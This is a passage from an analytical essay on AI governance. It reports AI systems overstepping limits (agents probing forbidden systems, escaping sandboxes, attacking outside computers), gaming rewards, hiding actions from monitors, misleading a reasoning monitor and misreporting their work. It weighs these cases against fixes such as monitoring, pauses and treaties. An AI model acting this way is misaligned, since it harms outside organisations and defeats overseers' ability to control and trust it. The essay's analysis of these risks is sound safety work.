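OpenAI found a more specific cause in a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that they were supposed to leave alone, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Agents also rarely gave up. Of the exercises they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Checking beforehand that every exercise has a solution would be a simple precaution. Teaching a model to stop when it meets an impossible task is harder, and OpenAI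 is still working on it.

People can therefore cite the same incident for opposite conclusions. Closing the connection would have kept Claude away from other people's computers, and that is a matter of competent management. But Claude attacked those computers once it could reach them because of a fault in alignment that nobody fully understands. Closing the connection is enough only where companies can keep a model contained. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a closed connection was not the missing safeguard in that case.

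### Measures that companies did adopt

Like any collection of disasters, these incidents are a biased sample, because they leave out the cases where a known fix was adopted and no disaster followed. Bengio and colleagues report that tests of what models can do are almost universal, and that monitoring is nearly universal among the most advanced systems, although the rigour varies a lot. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that testing by American and British government institutes materially improved the security of the company's systems.

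Some precautions took a lot of time or labor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several that the company took before it knew about the break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty, then reinstated those once staff had fixed them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

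One experiment suggests that fixing the exercises was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In hacking simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. But the company admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms, and that it overlooked some tests in its security drive, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic is also describing its own good decisions, so its account is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be.

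Both companies made changes within weeks, but only after the incidents had caused harm. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Anthropic asks its partners to check that the test is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the exercises can be solved, and monitor the runs live. Both companies also paused some of their work.

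### Grades and voluntary promises

Comparisons between companies could show whether these two are typical. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the index's summer 2025 grades for how well seven companies had prepared for existential risks. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five an F.

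The grades are more than a year old, and they combine a company's internal monitoring, which it can choose to adopt, with its strategy and research for controlling systems that might exceed human abilities. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so a company could fail because it neglected known measures or because no known measure would have earned it a pass. The differences between companies are better evidence that known measures are going unused than the low grades overall. Even so, the company with the best grade was the one whose models later broke into outside organisations without anyone noticing.

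There is little evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary promises. Anthropic publishes an account of how it is meeting its commitments. It last updated that account on 23 July 2026, the day it began the search that uncovered the break-ins. A company cannot report a lapse it has not discovered, so such accounts are a poor substitute for an outside audit. Bengio and colleagues say that audits of how AI companies organise their safety work are still uncommon. Developers also rarely test how dangerous an open-weight model becomes after someone retrains it to cause harm.

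They add that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing a risk threshold or when new regulations took effect. A revision can be reasonable, because the original threshold may have been badly chosen. But a promise that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes inconvenient is weak evidence of what that company will do under pressure. None of this provides an adoption rate comparable to the NTSB's, so the value of *a* for AI companies remains a guess.

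### What full adoption would leave unsolved

The weak conclusion has better support here than in the history of aviation or medicine, because the evidence comes from some of the companies that would have to adopt an alignment method. If OpenAI and Anthropic can leave a tested safeguard off where they most need it, they could also fail to use a future fix for misalignment.

Whether the strong conclusion follows depends on the hazard. Suppose that known measures could stop 80 out of 100 potential incidents, and that companies apply them 60% of the time. Then 52 incidents happen, and the known measures would have prevented 32 of them. Raising adoption to 70% would prevent eight more incidents, while research that extended the measures to 90 of the 100 would prevent six more if adoption stayed at 60%. Someone studying the 52 incidents would rightly say that most were preventable and that adoption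 deserved priority. Casper expects a much higher proportion to be preventable, which would strengthen the case for prioritizing adoption.

But perfect adoption would still leave 20 incidents. If one of those were a permanent loss of control, counting incidents would be a poor way to judge what mattered most, so Byrnes could accept every figure in the example and still put alignment first.

Casper could reply that containment and monitoring do not require a model to be aligned, so careful companies could use them against a misaligned model too. That is true for many present models and is a good reason to apply these measures everywhere now. But the measures have to withstand whatever the model can do, and a model, unlike a DC-10 door, can get better at defeating its safeguards. OpenAI's agents found a way out of an environment that the company had tested, and Mythos 5's reasoning would have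 misled a monitor built to catch this kind of recklessness.

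## What governance can do before a remedy is proven

Nobody has a verified remedy for misalignment, and containment may fail against more capable models. Governments may still have useful measures to adopt before researchers solve alignment. They have acted on other hazards before anyone had a proven fix, sometimes by setting a deadline that made companies develop one. Scientists have also stopped risky work while they decided on precautions, and several proposals for AI would keep everyone from building superintelligence for years.

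### Rules that forced a remedy into existence

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that takes effect before anyone has proven the technology needed to meet it. In the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. The government could fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that missed the standards. Manufacturers said they could not meet them, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences agreed in early 1972 that the technology was not yet available.

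Carmakers had not been trying very hard to reduce pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back work on pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. Such an agreement would have made commercial sense, because a cleaner car cost more to build and its buyer got almost nothing for the extra money. Once the law applied to every manufacturer, a company that spent money on cleaner exhaust no longer had to fear that its rivals would avoid the expense.

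Most carmakers chose the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that help carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons burn. Inventors had built versions in the 1950s, but the lead then added to petrol coated the metal and ruined the converter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, which no carmaker could have arranged alone.

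William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused to extend the deadline in 1972. A federal appeals court told him to reconsider, reasoning that a mistaken refusal could shut down a major manufacturer, while a mistaken extension would do comparatively little harm to the air. In April 1973 he gave the industry another year but set interim limits, and most 1975 models had converters. After further delays, the final limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, five or six years later than the law had originally required. Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides in 1977. Despite the delays, the law led carmakers to install converters, which they had shown little sign of doing voluntarily.

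The Montreal Protocol did something similar internationally. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and scientists had warned since 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it over roughly the next decade. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

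Substitutes were closer to ready for some uses than for others. Aerosol makers already had other propellants, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigerators and car air conditioning, chemists knew of promising compounds, but nobody made them on an industrial scale or had finished testing them for toxicity. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. Electronics companies thought the solvent they used to clean circuit boards would be especially hard to replace, but within months of the signing AT&T was promoting a cleaner derived from citrus peel.

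As substitutes arrived, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of refusing to join. One family of substitutes, the HFCs, were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty again in 2016 to reduce those too.

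These examples are all successes, so they are as biased a sample as a list of disasters. In 1990 California required 2% of the cars that large carmakers sold there in 1998 to have no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. In practice that meant electric cars. The batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for 1998 through 2002. Carmakers had about as much time as the 1970 law eventually gave them, but the batteries were not as close to working as the early catalytic converters had been.

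### Whether AI has a measurable emission

The American government could enforce its limits because an inspector could run a car on rollers, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants in it. CFCs could be measured too. Countries reported how many tonnes they made and traded, and outsiders could sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and the emissions soon dropped.

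Some AI hazards come close to this. A law could require that by 2030, openly available image generators withstand, say, 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining without producing sexual images of real people. The best methods for removing an ability now withstand several hundred steps. Developers would know the target, and an inspector could download the model and try to break it. The test would need updating as people invented new attacks, and the law might fail as California's did, but it would give companies a reason to work on a problem that mostly harms people who aren't their customers.

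Misalignment that a model hides is much harder to regulate this way. Lawmakers could set a maximum score on an alignment audit, but a falling score shows improvement only if the audit still catches the faults that remain. Volkswagen evaded a similar limit on emissions by selling diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

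Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a company that repeatedly trained a model against a required audit could teach it to recognise the audit without anyone intending to cheat. Monitoring the model in real use, like testing a car's emissions on the road, would expose faults that appear in ordinary work. It could still miss a model that behaved well because it had not yet had a good enough opportunity to misbehave.

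Governments could instead limit a measurable proxy for the harm, most obviously computing power. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules based on what a model can do. He is responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model that reaches a given level of capability if its safety and security have not improved to match. That would be a technology-forcing rule. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too weak to avoid them.

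A cap on computing power would avoid many of those disputes, but an AI company could comply by doing less research, even if it learned nothing about alignment. Under the 1970 law, by contrast, carmakers could sell cars only by making them cleaner. The American court's reasoning is also harder to apply to AI. Mistakenly delaying the car standards meant a year of dirtier air, whereas mistakenly allowing a company to build superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

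### The pause before Asilomar

People can also stop work that may be dangerous before they know the remedy. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or putting genes from tumour viruses into a species that lives in the human gut. Nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous, and no law prohibited them, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

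The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They kept the most worrying experiments on hold. One precaution was to work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had a suitable strain yet, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed more than a year to make one. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

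Conditions were unusually favourable for the rules on recombinant DNA. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and nobody had a product to sell. The rules came under more strain once laboratories were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

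### AI companies that stopped

Anthropic had promised something similar in advance. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The company removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, because a careful company that drops out of a close race may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a close race is also when a company is most tempted to hurry, and so when the pledge would have been most useful.

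Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training and tests went ahead |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
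| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller-scale research continued |

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that the Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI could take these steps without solving alignment, though the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

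OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its test environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and also cut the models off from the internet.

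OpenAI decided for itself when its security overhaul was enough to resume frontier training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

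Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company said, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This is an example of a company refusing to release a model with a known alignment fault. The decision was relatively easy, though, because customers would have noticed the fault and OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months.

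Anthropic says it delayed because it wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and that no incident prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

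Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see the day it starts. The post concedes that the company mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the date probably did move. But the public cannot check how long the delay lasts or whether the work done during it was sufficient.

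### Why one company's pause achieves little

A company can keep its promises to pause and still barely delay a dangerous system if its rivals keep working. Suppose the leading company would finish such a system in 12 months and its closest rival in 14. If only the leader pauses for six months, the rival finishes first, and the system arrives two months later. A rule that stopped both companies for six months would delay it by six months.

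Even the leader's own schedule may hardly change. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model puts the figure slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay. Both claims can be true, since six weeks may matter a lot to a company's market position but barely change when superintelligence arrives.

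In the same model, a waiting period has a larger effect. If a developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the automation of research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule covers every small improvement to an AI model. As with an emission limit, an inspector could check compliance, in this case by counting the days in the company's records.

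People inside AI companies have asked for rules that bind everyone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to slowing down.

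Amodei says that only a law can secure wide compliance, and the pauses of 2026 support this view. Each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and its rivals were free to continue. Carmakers in the 1960s were in much the same position until Congress set one deadline for all of them.

### Not building as the missing fix

A defender of the argument from disasters can use this history to restore the analogy. On this view, not building the dangerous system has always been a known fix, and it requires no new invention. An inspector can tell whether a data centre is running far more easily than whether a model is honest. If superintelligence then caused a catastrophe, the failure would have been one of governance, because people could have prevented it by not building the system, just as waiting for a warmer day would probably have saved Challenger's crew.

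The argument is right that a halt doesn't depend on alignment research. But NASA could have postponed its launch with a single decision because nobody else was waiting to fly the shuttle. An AI company that decides not to build superintelligence prevents only the disaster it would have caused itself. Preventing all such disasters requires everyone capable of building superintelligence to refrain for as long as it remains dangerous. Nobody has tested a measure of that kind, so it is still a proposal rather than a known fix.

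The definition also becomes too easy to satisfy if abstaining counts as a fix, because not flying would have prevented every air crash. Regulators do sometimes ground aircraft. After an engine fell off a DC-10 in Chicago in 1979 and 273 people died, the FAA grounded every DC-10 in the country. It let them fly again five weeks later, once investigators had traced the engine's separation to damage from a maintenance shortcut and inspectors knew where to look for such damage. The grounding was tolerable because investigators could find out fairly quickly what would make the aircraft safe.

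### Plan A and a full shutdown

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for buying time. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal, under which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the two countries would jointly control the supply of AI chips, locate existing ones, audit every data centre and share their research. Each would also be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down.

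Plan A also discusses Plan S, which would shut AI development down altogether. It expresses sympathy for a shutdown but argues that one would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, prefers Plan S. He thinks people working with AI systems on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers, and he values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

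Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, sooner than under either treaty, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause without China, and asks whether Amodei would accept one that bound everybody. The answer matters because a treaty could address that worry but not Amodei's other two objections.

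**Verification.** Large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start with those sites and companies. Research is harder to monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that people disagree about the risks. Better methods can also make an inspector's threshold obsolete. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. Plan A tries to prevent this by restricting software research too, but that requires monitoring what people study as well as what they build.

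Verification also requires rivals to reveal information. One study in Hatz's review found that countries have shared complex nuclear safety technology only where they trusted each other a good deal, because sharing it can expose sensitive information. The same fear has limited outside evaluation of AI companies within the United States, which is a much smaller step. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators are not getting all of it, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

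A treaty has to last. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead and rejected it. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better. On one reading in Hatz's review, this was because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the weapons. An AI treaty might have to wait for a similar balance.

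Even a treaty that governments sign may not last long enough. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. A collapse could also leave the world in more danger than when the treaty began. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A stops software from improving around 2030 while the world goes on building computers. Total computing power would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and 10,000 times as large by 2040. If the deal broke down then, AI systems could improve themselves much faster than they could have without it. Freezing chip production as well would reduce this danger but make the treaty more expensive and so harder to keep.

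Delaying advanced AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But if that year also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of the eight billion people alive, on average. Under these invented assumptions, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. An early year of delay with intensive research might easily do that, but the thirtieth year of a halt during which nobody had learned anything probably would not.

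A halt need not give up all of AI's benefits, since people could keep using the systems they already have. Plan A projects explosive economic growth in the United States even during its slowdown, although Mowshowitz thinks its economic projections are too optimistic. A full shutdown would give up more, including the help that more capable models might provide with alignment research, which Leike's plan depends on and Soares distrusts.

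If governments halt AI development, someone eventually has to decide when it is safe to resume. The FAA could point to a damaged engine mount, and the biologists who met at Asilomar had bacteria they could test. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, but evaluation awareness and hidden faults would make that confidence as hard to reach during a halt as it is now. Governments would also face growing pressure to accept weak evidence, because each year of waiting would cost money and people would get used to being safe.

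### Whether a halt only postpones the problem

Byrnes's original objection, that the method for building superintelligence will keep spreading whether or not anyone can align it, applies to all these proposals. On this view, a halt without technical progress would end with no better chance of a good outcome than when it began, and possibly a worse one if chips had become cheaper in the meantime.

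If a catastrophe is otherwise likely, delaying it by ten years would be a large benefit to eight billion people, even if the danger afterwards was the same. A halt might also last longer than its critics expect. Asilomar's participants did not know that most of their worries would prove exaggerated, and researchers could likewise learn during a halt that alignment is easier than it now looks.

But those years would do far more good if people used them for research, and a treaty alone would not ensure that. The biologists of 1974 had a strong incentive to develop precautions because they wanted to get back to their experiments. An AI company that a treaty stopped for ten years might dismiss its alignment researchers, since it would have no new product for them to make safe. Governments would then have to pay for the work themselves, decide how capable a model the researchers could study, and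 find people whom both the American and Chinese governments would accept as judges of when the work was finished.
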